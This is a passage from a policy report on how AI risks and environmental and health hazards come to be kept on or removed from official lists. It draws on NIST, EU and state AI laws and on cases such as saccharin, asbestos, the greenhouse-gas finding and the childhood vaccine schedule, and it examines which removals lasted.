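Verfassungsblog (2025) offers a reason why discrimination loses these contests. Harm to individuals from AI is hard to see and prove, so it sounds abstract, while "innovation" sounds like a benefit to everyone. Without legal rules, no court decisions establish who is accountable. If this is right, the delay could weaken the case for the rules in 2027, because few people will have been able to document the harm by then.

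### Competition as a reason

Google and Anthropic both changed promises that could have lost them business, and both linked the change to competitors. Google's executives also gave a political reason, that democracies should lead in AI. The commercial explanation still holds, because the same change made it easier for Google to sell to governments. A defender of Anthropic could make the serious safety argument that a pause by one careful company would only let less careful ones take the lead. But that argument would apply to any promise that a rival has not made.

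The Paris declaration is a less certain case of commercial influence. France wanted investment, and a warning about catastrophe would not have helped attract it. But many countries cared more about unequal access to AI than about French investment, so commerce is only part of the explanation.

### What research on policy dismantling adds

In a 1972 essay on the "issue-attention cycle", Anthony Downs argued that the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would cost, and gradually loses interest. AI policy seems to have followed this pattern, moving from warnings at the 2023 Bletchley summit to talk of opportunity at the Paris summit.

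The public has not lost interest, however. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails for AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that most people do not suffer from directly, so worries about electricity prices and jobs may last longer. His theory fits institutions better. He expected those created during the alarm to outlive it, and the British and American institutes have survived under new names.

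Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) explains that policies that have stayed the same for years become likely to change suddenly when people start to see the issue differently (a change in its "policy image") or when a different institution gets to decide it. Both have happened with AI. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI rules as needless friction, in the United States and increasingly in Europe. In the United States, decisions about NIST's list also moved from the agency's workshops to the White House.

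Trump's order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" is an unusually direct attempt to change a policy image. Hindustan Times reported that it was meant to improve negative public perceptions. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Michael Bauer and colleagues, in *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), looked at how politicians cut policies while trying to win credit or avoid blame. They distinguished four strategies by whether politicians actually decide to cut something and whether they want people to notice:

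| Strategy | Decision to cut? | Visible? | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active dismantling | Yes | Yes | White House orders NIST deletions |
| Symbolic action | No | Yes | US institute loses "safety" in 2025 but keeps most of its work |
| Arena shifting | Yes | Hardly | EU drafters leave discrimination to the high-risk rules |
| Default | No | No | Ministers let the Seoul promise of shared risk thresholds lapse |

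The match is inexact in places. For example, the EU drafters published every version of the code, so campaigners noticed the change at once. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is closest to arena shifting, although OpenAI also made that change public, in a change log.

The distinction between open and hidden dismantling helps explain why the American cases look so different. The White House put the NIST deletions in a published plan because many of its supporters wanted them. In June 2026 it told the testing centre to stop publishing assessments, but it had no such reason to advertise that instruction, which became public only through people familiar with the matter. A survey of announced removals will therefore overstate the role of politics, because politicians announce the cuts that win them credit, and cuts made for commercial reasons or by doing nothing are easier to miss.

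## What happened when environmental and health hazards were taken off official lists?

The removals that lasted each covered a single substance and were based on a public record of evidence about it. The US government took saccharin off its list of likely carcinogens in 2000, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the solvent methyl ethyl ketone off its list of hazardous air pollutants in 2005. Two much larger changes, to the childhood vaccine schedule and to the official finding on greenhouse gases, relied far less on new evidence about the hazard. By early December 2026, a court had suspended the vaccine change, and the greenhouse gas change was in force but under challenge. Courts can also overturn protections, as when one threw out an asbestos ban that the EPA had spent ten years preparing.

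### Saccharin

The government listed saccharin, an artificial sweetener, as a likely human carcinogen in 1981. The evidence came from rats, which developed bladder cancer more often when saccharin made up 5 to 7.5 per cent of their diet, according to a 1997 notice from the NIH, the federal medical research agency. The Food and Drug Administration had proposed a ban in 1977 because of such results, but Congress let saccharin stay on sale with a warning label.

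Researchers later found that the rats fell ill because large doses of sodium saccharin changed their urine so that crystals containing calcium phosphate formed in it. The crystals damaged the bladder lining, and its repeated repair made tumours more likely. Human urine has a different composition, and in 1999 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to people and moved saccharin to its "not classifiable" group, according to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency. Studies of people who used saccharin had also found no link to bladder cancer, according to the NIH notice.

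The National Toxicology Program, which prepares the federal Report on Carcinogens, invited public comments on saccharin in July 1997. Its outside advisers then voted 4 to 3 to keep the listing (Oncology NEWS International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen*). The programme removed saccharin anyway in May 2000, after the International Agency for Research on Cancer had reclassified it. Kenneth Olden, the director of the institute that issued the report, called the original listing "a prudent, protective step" and said the tumours seen in rats arose in a way that did not apply to people (Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*).

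The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, thought delisting saccharin was a serious mistake. CSPI's director, Michael Jacobson, cited animal studies in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that had found cancer in other organs, including the lungs and ovaries. The group also complained that the diet-food industry had lobbied for removal since 1997, and argued that saccharin might cause cancer by more than one mechanism. The lobbying doesn't show that the evidence was wrong, but the objection about mechanisms is fair, because explaining one kind of tumour does not rule out others. The close vote shows that qualified people disagreed.

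Other government bodies followed over the next decade. Congress and President Clinton ended the warning labels later in 2000, and California removed saccharin from its list in April 2001. The EPA stopped treating it as hazardous waste in 2010, seven years after companies petitioned for the change, according to KUNC's *Saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* (2010). These decisions were not independent confirmations, since California had listed saccharin because the federal and international bodies did, as OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* explains, and the EPA had also relied on outside health agencies. A mistaken delisting could therefore have spread just as easily.

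The National Toxicology Program still publishes its reason for removing each substance from its Report on Carcinogens. According to *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens*, some substances were removed because nobody in the United States was exposed to them, and others because there was insufficient evidence that they cause cancer. Readers can therefore tell which substances scientists think are probably harmless and which are merely out of use.

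### Hazardous air pollutants

Congress wrote the original list of hazardous air pollutants in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, naming almost 190 pollutants or groups of pollutants. Under section 112(b)(3) of the act, anyone can petition the EPA to add or delete a substance, and the agency has 18 months to decide after receiving a complete petition.

The EPA can delete a substance only if there are adequate data on its health and environmental effects, and the data show that its emissions, its concentration in the air and its build-up in living things or on the ground may not reasonably be anticipated to cause any harm. The petitioner has to show this, unless the EPA reaches the same conclusion on its own initiative. If nobody has studied a substance properly, it stays on the list. To add a substance, a petitioner needs to show only that it is known to cause harm or may reasonably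 be anticipated to do so. Both tests therefore favour listing when the evidence is uncertain.

Three chemical manufacturers (AlliedSignal, BASF and DSM) petitioned the EPA to delete caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon, from its list of hazardous air pollutants. The EPA agreed in *Hazardous Air Pollutant List; Modification* (1996). A panel of the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, petitioned to delete methyl ethyl ketone, which is common in paints and coatings, on behalf of its makers. The EPA granted that request in *List of Hazardous Air Pollutants, Petition Process, Lesser Quantity Designations* (2005). Both deletions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

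A factory counts as a major source of hazardous pollution if its emissions reach 10 tons a year of any one listed pollutant or 25 tons of all of them together. Once a substance is deleted from the list, emissions of it no longer count towards these limits. Other rules can still apply. For example, the EPA continues to regulate methyl ethyl ketone as an ingredient of smog.

The EPA has granted only four deletions under this procedure. The other two were a group of surfactants in 2000 and the solvent EGBE in 2004. It added its first new pollutant, 1-bromopropane, in 2022. The small number of additions points to a weakness in the petition system. Manufacturers have good reason to pay for studies that support a deletion, but people who breathe an unlisted pollutant may not know it is there.

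The procedure is also slow. Dow Chemical petitioned in September 2019 to delete 2-BEB, a chemical used in paint. The EPA accepted the petition as complete in November 2021 but did not propose to grant it until December 2025, far past the 18-month deadline. Such decisions can take more than ten years, according to E&E News' *EPA seeks rare deletion from hazardous air pollutant list*. Dow argues that the delay harms the environment, because paint makers could use 2-BEB in place of similar chemicals that would add to hazardous emissions.

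### The asbestos ban

In July 1989, after ten years of work on the rule, the EPA ordered a phased ban on nearly all products containing asbestos. Asbestos is a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen. The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 with future benefits discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

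Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule. The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 then required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. The judges found that the agency had compared a ban with no further regulation but had not properly examined the options in between, such as warning labels or stricter workplace controls. The court also thought some of the costs unreasonable. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost at least $43 million for each life saved.

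The court also found that the EPA had made a procedural error. The agency had estimated some people's exposure by analogy with similar products, but it adopted this method too late for manufacturers to comment on it.

After the ruling, the ban survived only for new uses and a few products that were no longer on the market. The government still recognised asbestos as a carcinogen and limited exposure at work. Companies had also been abandoning asbestos, partly because injured workers were suing. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year or less by the early 2020s. Because other rules and the courts recognised the hazard, asbestos use fell without a general ban, but imports did not end.

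Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged that rule in the Fifth Circuit too. In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, which it expected to take about 30 months. The EPA dropped the plan in July after public criticism, so the rule remained in force while the case continued.

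### The law that slows a rescission

*Rescission* is the formal withdrawal of a rule or official finding by the body that made it. The US Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that courts should judge a rescission by the same standard as a new rule. The Transportation Department had required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, but withdrew the requirement in 1981, soon after Ronald Reagan became president. It explained that most carmakers planned to use automatic belts, which drivers could detach.

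The Court found this explanation inadequate. Detachable belts might be a reason to doubt the value of belts, but they did not justify abandoning airbags, and the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that rescinds a rule must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts to its choice. Four justices, dissenting in part, added that a change of president is a reasonable basis for an agency to reassess a programme's costs and benefits, as long as it stays within the law. The department wrote a new requirement in 1984.

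*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it easier for federal agencies to change policy. The federal broadcasting regulator had begun to punish isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change, show that the law permits it and give good reasons. It must explain itself in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. An agency can therefore reverse its own finding that something is dangerous if it acknowledges the earlier finding and explains in detail why it now disagrees.

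Both decisions largely do not apply to voluntary guidance. Agencies can usually issue or withdraw it without asking for public comment. Courts normally review only final actions with legal consequences, and someone who objects to a deletion from an advisory document can rarely show that it changed a right or duty. The main exception is guidance that other laws rely on, such as the vaccine schedule, which many laws use.

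Congress can also undo a recent rule by passing a joint resolution that the president signs. It did this to a 2024 EPA rule on factories that emit certain persistent air pollutants, according to a notice on govinfo, and the EPA then only had to delete the rule's text. Congress doesn't need a scientific record to pass such a resolution, which bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law.

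These requirements caused the first Trump administration a lot of trouble. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked about 250 challenges to deregulation and other agency policies from that term. The administration lost nearly 80 per cent of them, counting cases in which it withdrew a policy after being sued. Earlier administrations lost roughly 30 per cent of such cases, by common estimates. The comparison is imperfect, because opponents choose which policies to challenge and the total includes subjects such as immigration. Many of the early defeats also came from haste, such as when agencies delayed existing rules without inviting comments.

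It is too early to calculate a meaningful success rate for the second term, because courts have not yet ruled on whether some of the largest rescissions are lawful. Of the two described below, one is currently suspended and the other is in force.

### The greenhouse-gas finding

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to decide, based on the science, whether they endanger the public. The agency concluded in 2009 that six of them do, including carbon dioxide and methane. This *endangerment finding* became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions under three presidents, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*.

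The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Its main argument was that it now reads the act as giving it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It cited two recent Supreme Court decisions in support. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

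This approach has an advantage under *Fox* because an agency that argues it never had the power to act does not have to show that its earlier scientific findings were wrong. A victory on this ground could also last longer than one based on science. If the Supreme Court agreed with the EPA's reading, then however strong the evidence became, a later administration could not restore the finding unless Congress changed the law.

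*Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the agency's case as weak because the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's reading of the statute in 2007 and rarely reconsiders its statutory interpretations. The professor is sympathetic to that reading and once drafted a brief in its favour. Chief Justice Roberts also made clear in *Loper Bright* that the ruling did not call earlier interpretations into question.

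The EPA's second argument was that limits on American vehicles would be futile. The agency first based this claim on a draft report by a small group of climate sceptics, according to the challengers' court filing (quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). A federal court had found that the group violated transparency laws, and the government has since disbanded it. In the final rule, the EPA replaced the report with a new analysis, and the challengers say the agency had not previously disclosed the data and methods behind it. If they are right, the EPA has repeated one of its mistakes from the asbestos case.

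Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and a coalition that included 24 states followed a month later. The case then moved slowly, partly because the challengers asked to postpone the main written arguments while the EPA considered a request to reverse the rescission. In July they also sought a 30-day pause so that the agency could redo the futility analysis. Menton, who supports the rescission, calls the grounds for that pause trivial and suspects the challengers of waiting for a new president in 2029. Even if they do want the delay, their objection may be sound. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained that the court had set no schedule for the main arguments by mid-August.

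On 5 October the court refused a request from young plaintiffs to suspend the rescission during the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). The refusal did not settle whether the rescission is lawful, and the court appears not to have ruled on that question by early December. For now, the finding and the vehicle standards are no longer in force.

### The childhood vaccine schedule

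The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published a recommended vaccine schedule for children every year since 1995. The hazards on this list are diseases, and listing one means recommending that every child be vaccinated against it. No statute requires the schedule, but many laws refer to it, including rules on insurance coverage, manufacturers' protection from lawsuits and which vaccines pharmacists may give.

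Until 2025, a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, led the annual revision. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all its members in June 2025 and appointed others. The government stopped recommending routine Covid-19 vaccines for children that year and, in December, the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. On 5 January 2026, the acting head of the CDC approved a wider revision without going through the committee.

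The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) notes that the January revision downgraded some vaccines but removed none from the schedule. Rotavirus and influenza vaccines, for example, went from being recommended for all children to being a decision for parents to make with a doctor. Together with the 2025 changes, the revision reduced the number of diseases covered by routine recommendations from 17 to 11.

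The revision followed a presidential memorandum that told officials to compare American practice with that of other developed countries. The research service found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the schedule. The assessment behind the revision compared the United States with 20 such countries and argued that fewer universal recommendations could restore public trust and so raise vaccination rates. It cited evidence that trust in health care had declined, but none that changing a recommendation increases vaccine use. It also included little about how common or costly the diseases are in the United States.

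Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, shows why the national data matter. Danish officials estimated that the disease killed about one child every five years, and chose not to recommend the vaccine. Finland, Norway and Sweden recommend it because it keeps children out of hospital. Before vaccination began in the United States in 2006, rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 young children in hospital and killed 20 to 60 each year. One analysis found that vaccination had cut hospital admissions by a median of 80 per cent by 2017. The vaccine can cause a serious bowel obstruction in about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants, but for each case it prevents hundreds of admissions for rotavirus. The assessment does not weigh these figures, though the American government could reasonably weigh them as Denmark did.

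The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointment of 13 committee members and all the new committee's votes. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that both the schedule and the new committee were unlawful. According to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026), he also held that the CDC's memo was a final action that a court could review. The schedule returned to its May 2025 version.

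The government appealed in April. Siri, a critic of the ruling, writes in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the appeal contested only the suspension of the committee's members, not the suspension of the schedule. If Siri is right, the old schedule would remain in place even if the government wins. The appeal judges seemed doubtful about the part they were asked to review. At the hearing on 6 October, one said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

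President Trump tried again on 10 August with an order to reduce the recommended vaccines from 17 to 11 and to replace the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with separate shots, which are not available in the United States (WFAE's *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026)). KFF, a health research organisation, expected the order to have little immediate effect (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026)). By mid-November, officials had missed the order's deadline for new recommendations, and the advisory committee's next meeting was not due until February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*.

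### States and doctors keep their own schedules

Without waiting for the courts, 27 states and the District of Columbia had said by 20 January 2026 that they would not follow the federal recommendations for at least some childhood vaccines, according to *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026). Twenty-five of these 28 governments had rejected them for all childhood vaccines, up from nine in September. Most turned to the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule, which twelve medical and health organisations endorsed, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review).

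By March the total had reached 30. It included every state with a Democratic governor, but also Alaska, Mississippi, New Hampshire and Vermont, which have Republican governors. A child's official vaccine schedule now depends partly on state elections. Virginia, for example, joined in February after a Democrat succeeded a Republican as governor, according to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *29 States and D.C. Now Reject Federal Vaccine Guidance*.

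These states could act quickly because doctors had a complete alternative ready and because states already decide which vaccines schools require. The Supreme Court left that power in place on 3 December, when it refused to grant a boy in Maine a religious exemption from the state's school vaccine rules. The boy's father had applied to the Court one day after the United States lost its measles elimination status, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). The schedule changes probably did not cause that loss, since the January revision kept the measles vaccine on the universal list and vaccination rates were already falling. But Kates and Bell warned that conflicting advice could lower those rates further.

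### Which removals held

| Case | Who acted | Record | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin, 2000 | National Toxicology Program | Mechanism in rats, human studies, public comments | Still off the list |
| Caprolactam, 1996, and methyl ethyl ketone, 2005 | EPA, on manufacturers' petitions | Data on health and environmental effects | No sign of relisting |
| Asbestos ban, 1991 | Federal appeals court | EPA had not examined milder options | New, narrower ban since 2024, challenged in court |
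| Greenhouse-gas finding, 2026 | EPA | Mainly a new reading of the law | Rescission in force, case undecided |
| Childhood vaccine schedule, 2026 | CDC | Comparison with other countries, little American data | Suspended by a court |

The decisions differ most clearly in the question each agency answered. For saccharin and the air pollutants, officials asked whether the substance harms people at the levels they encounter. Reversing those decisions would require new evidence of harm, and apparently nobody has produced enough. For greenhouse gases, the EPA asked whether the law lets it act, and the CDC relied heavily on other countries' practice and on public trust. Neither agency showed that the danger had shrunk, so opponents can still use all the evidence that supported the original listings.

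The size of a change also matters. Few people had reason to oppose delisting an ingredient of nylon, whereas the greenhouse-gas and vaccine decisions affect entire industries or nearly every family. Large changes attract well-funded opponents and may end up in court even when good evidence supports them. Observers have also had more than twenty years to assess the older removals, but less than a year to assess the two from 2026. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, but size alone does not account for the problems with the vaccine schedule. The CDC skipped its own advisory process, and the government apparently did not appeal when the resulting schedule was suspended.

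Requiring an agency to justify its decisions with a documented record makes it harder to drop a hazard without good reason, but it can also block protections. The EPA's asbestos ban failed under this requirement, and the agency took 33 years to write another.

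## What makes recognition of an AI risk last?

Recognition of an AI risk lasts longest when people other than the list's owner depend on the entry and can act if it is removed. A statute offers only limited protection. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI, but repealed it two years later, before any of its duties had taken effect. Recognition has lasted better for risks that produce visible incidents or regular test results than for risks whose victims rarely learn what happened to them.

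### How long laws, programmes and orders survive

Passing a law and repealing one involve different politics, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). A law often passes when activists and the media draw attention to a new problem. Repeal then becomes politically difficult because groups organise to protect what the law gives them. *Quest for Durability*, a review of research on the subject, cites Herbert Kaufman's 1976 claim that all public policies eventually become immortal for this reason.

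Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested that idea in 2010 by following federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. According to a summary by the political scientist Eric Patashnik for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, they found that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years, which adds up to between a third and two-fifths over the decade. AI risk lists are still in this vulnerable period, since NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023 and most of the others are younger.

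Presidents can revoke an executive order without a vote, yet most orders survive. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how long things last and what makes them end sooner. She expected orders to be revoked sooner if the president's party also controlled Congress when he signed them, because he would have had less need to compromise. Her results supported her theory, but they depend partly on the more than 360 mostly obsolete orders that Ronald Reagan revoked on a single day in 1986. Those make up about 23 per cent of the revocations in her data, and the main effects she found are weaker without them.

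Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended the data to 2021 and found that about 75 per cent of all presidential orders had never been revoked. Orders that immediately moved or reassigned government property or staff were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked than others. A change of party mainly increased the risk of revocation for orders that needed continuing enforcement.

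President Biden's AI order fits this finding. When Trump revoked it, developers no longer had to report their safety tests, but the government's testing institute, which already had staff and agreements with companies, survived under another name. The order fits Thrower's theory less well. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, so it should have been relatively safe, but it lasted less than 15 months. The averages are a poor guide to how long an order will last when the other party has campaigned against it. New presidents usually target only a few orders. *Between Two Fires* counts nine of George W. Bush's orders that Barack Obama rescinded in 2009, and eleven of Obama's that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017.

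A new president can also undo a predecessor's reversal. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Presidents of alternating parties then changed the policy in 1993, 2001 and 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. A future president could restore misinformation to NIST's list just as quickly, and the next could delete it again.

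### Why Colorado repealed its law before it began

A legislature has to vote to change a statute, which gives people who want the law to keep recognizing a risk time to object. In Colorado, opponents of recognition used that time more effectively.

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of their systems every year, and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*, Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act, worried soon after it passed that it went too far. Legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026.

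Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) describes how quickly the act then collapsed. On 9 April xAI sued, arguing that the act would force it to change the output of its Grok model to match the state's view of fairness. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had intervened against a state AI law. The department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes would make companies take race and sex into account. Three days later a judge suspended enforcement, with the state's agreement. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

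Colorado's new act drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the annual assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Employers must also keep records for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026).

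Even these duties are contested. In October, business groups asked the attorney general to revisit his draft rules, partly because they would have little time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). A court order also bars him from starting enforcement for now.

The lawsuit and the federal intervention probably hastened the repeal, but the governor's doubts and the delays came first. The act also never had time to win supporters. Drawing on cases that include airline deregulation and farm subsidies, Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and change the politics around them. Companies were already paying to prepare for Colorado's act, but nobody had yet used it to challenge a rejected job application. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI have the same weakness until December 2027.

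The replacement act may be better at giving people a reason to defend it. If people receive notices that software helped to turn them down, some will ask why, and a few may find evidence for a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

### What happens to a law that cites NIST's framework

Colorado's original act also gave a defence in court to companies that followed the AI RMF or a similar international standard and that found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker advises clients to keep the programmes they built for this purpose as good practice, but the new statute gives companies no legal benefit for having them.

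Texas still offers a defence of this kind. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through its own review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework. A 2025 Montana law requires operators of critical infrastructure run by AI to consider the latest version of the AI RMF when they write their risk policies.

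Because these laws refer to the latest version, a deletion by NIST can change what counts as compliance in Texas or Montana without any state legislator voting on it. If NIST removed the section on harmful bias from the profile, a Texas company could stop measuring bias and still qualify for the defence. However, the White House's instruction named only the AI RMF, so NIST may not change the profile. A court might also decide that a legislature cannot adopt a document nobody has written yet, and apply the version that existed when the law passed.

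A law that cites one fixed version of NIST's AI RMF would be protected from silent deletions, but it would also exclude later improvements. The current version predates AI agents that can break into other companies' computers, so a law tied to it would not include later advice about them. Legislators who want to keep a particular risk recognized can avoid both problems by naming the risk in the statute and citing NIST only for methods.

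The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, under which NIST wrote the AI RMF, tells the agency to define aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness and bias, but that passage does not mention misinformation or climate change. NIST would therefore find it harder to justify deleting bias from the framework altogether than deleting the other two, although few people could sue over a change to voluntary guidance.

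### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A risk that appears in many states' laws should be hard to remove, because each legislature has to act separately. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have therefore tried to override state laws all at once, which is known as preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describe most of the attempts in the table. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft.

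| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Dec 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws | In force, but no court has struck down a state AI law as a result |
| Mar 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
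| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year override | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal declaring that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on developers in three areas | A sponsor is rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive |

None of these attempts has become a statute, but federal pressure has changed what states do. The Justice Department's intervention contributed to Colorado's repeal. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, by contrast,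 signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a technology trade group's veto request.

The November elections made a complete federal override of state AI laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and now hold 30 governorships. Some Republicans also object to preemption. Fiefia, who has since won a seat in the state Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill, and said at a debate in Washington in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

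Companies have a reasonable case for a single rulebook. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, said that conflicting requirements cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. A federal minimum would only partly solve this, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules. It would also be unclear whether a state's rules count as "stricter" if they list a risk that Congress left out.

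### How narrowly California and New York define risk

California and New York have written severe AI risks into law, but the definitions leave out most social harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

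- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons or through crimes that a model commits largely on its own. After negotiations with the governor, legislators amended it to follow California's definition closely. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

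Neither law would cover a model that manipulates a million voters or a hiring system that rejects thousands of qualified women, unless the result was a single incident of the size and kind the law specifies. These narrow definitions may have helped the laws survive, because they give opponents little to attack as ideological and affect only a few rich companies. But writing a short list into law also makes omissions harder to correct. California requires a state department to review each year which models and developers its law should cover, but the review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

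### Evidence, measurement and other lists

Requiring evidence for removal helps keep a risk on a list, because the list's owner must explain what has changed. This is why saccharin and some air pollutants were removed only after years of study. The clearest AI example is the EU's list of high-risk uses, from which the Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk. Hiring and credit scoring remain on that list, but legislators postponed the duties that apply to them without having to meet that test. A rule on removal therefore gives weak protection unless it also covers delay.

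Continuing to measure a risk keeps the record up to date and makes a growing danger difficult to ignore. For example, the federal practices of October 2026 for AI agents that act without instruction define a "near-miss" as well as an incident and include reporting among their five stages, according to National Law Review. If companies follow these practices, evidence will accumulate even in years without a disaster. When Colorado legislators dropped the duty on discrimination, they also dropped the annual assessments and reports to the attorney general that would have shown whether they were right to do so.

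Including a risk on several lists protects its recognition only if the lists' owners decide independently. Manipulation is the best AI example of this protection working, because OpenAI had to put it back on one of its own lists after the EU code made it compulsory, although it returned without any capability tiers. The state laws that refer to NIST's latest text lack this independence, since a single federal edit could weaken all of them.

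### Who defends an entry

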